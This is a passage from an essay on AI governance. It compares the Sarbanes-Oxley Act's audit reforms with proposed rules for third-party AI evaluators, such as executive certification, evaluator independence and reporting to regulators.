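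Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. It left auditing to private firms but changed the powers and duties of those involved. Chief executives and finance chiefs must now certify their companies' financial reports, and may go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. The act bars audit firms from providing many other services to the companies they audit, including internal auditing. An independent committee of the board must hire and oversee the auditor. The PCAOB, the new overseer of auditors, inspects audit firms, which had previously relied on peer review.

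Congress also did not make a clean audit a defence for the company. The SEC can still bring a civil case over false accounts that an auditor approved, and investors can still sue. In this respect, Sarbanes-Oxley is much closer to California's enacted law than to the first version of SB 813.

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight. They would have auditors examine an AI system's data, model and deployment. They believe this could make companies accountable without discouraging innovation.

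The comparison has limits. Congress introduced many reforms at once, so it is hard to tell which improved company accounts, and fraud has not disappeared. Financial auditors also work with detailed accounting rules and a common unit, money. An evaluator deciding whether a model could help build a weapon has neither, and copying the institutions of accounting would not supply the missing tests.

The law could, however, deal with a problem that the evaluator reports and the developer leaves unfixed. It could require a named executive to certify that the developer's controls worked, with penalties for a knowingly false statement. It could also bar the evaluator from selling the developer other services and require the evaluator to tell a regulator when the board ignored a serious finding. A public body could inspect the evaluator's files, and injured people could still go to court. The evaluators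 could remain private, but the government would need enough people who understood their tests to know when to overrule them.
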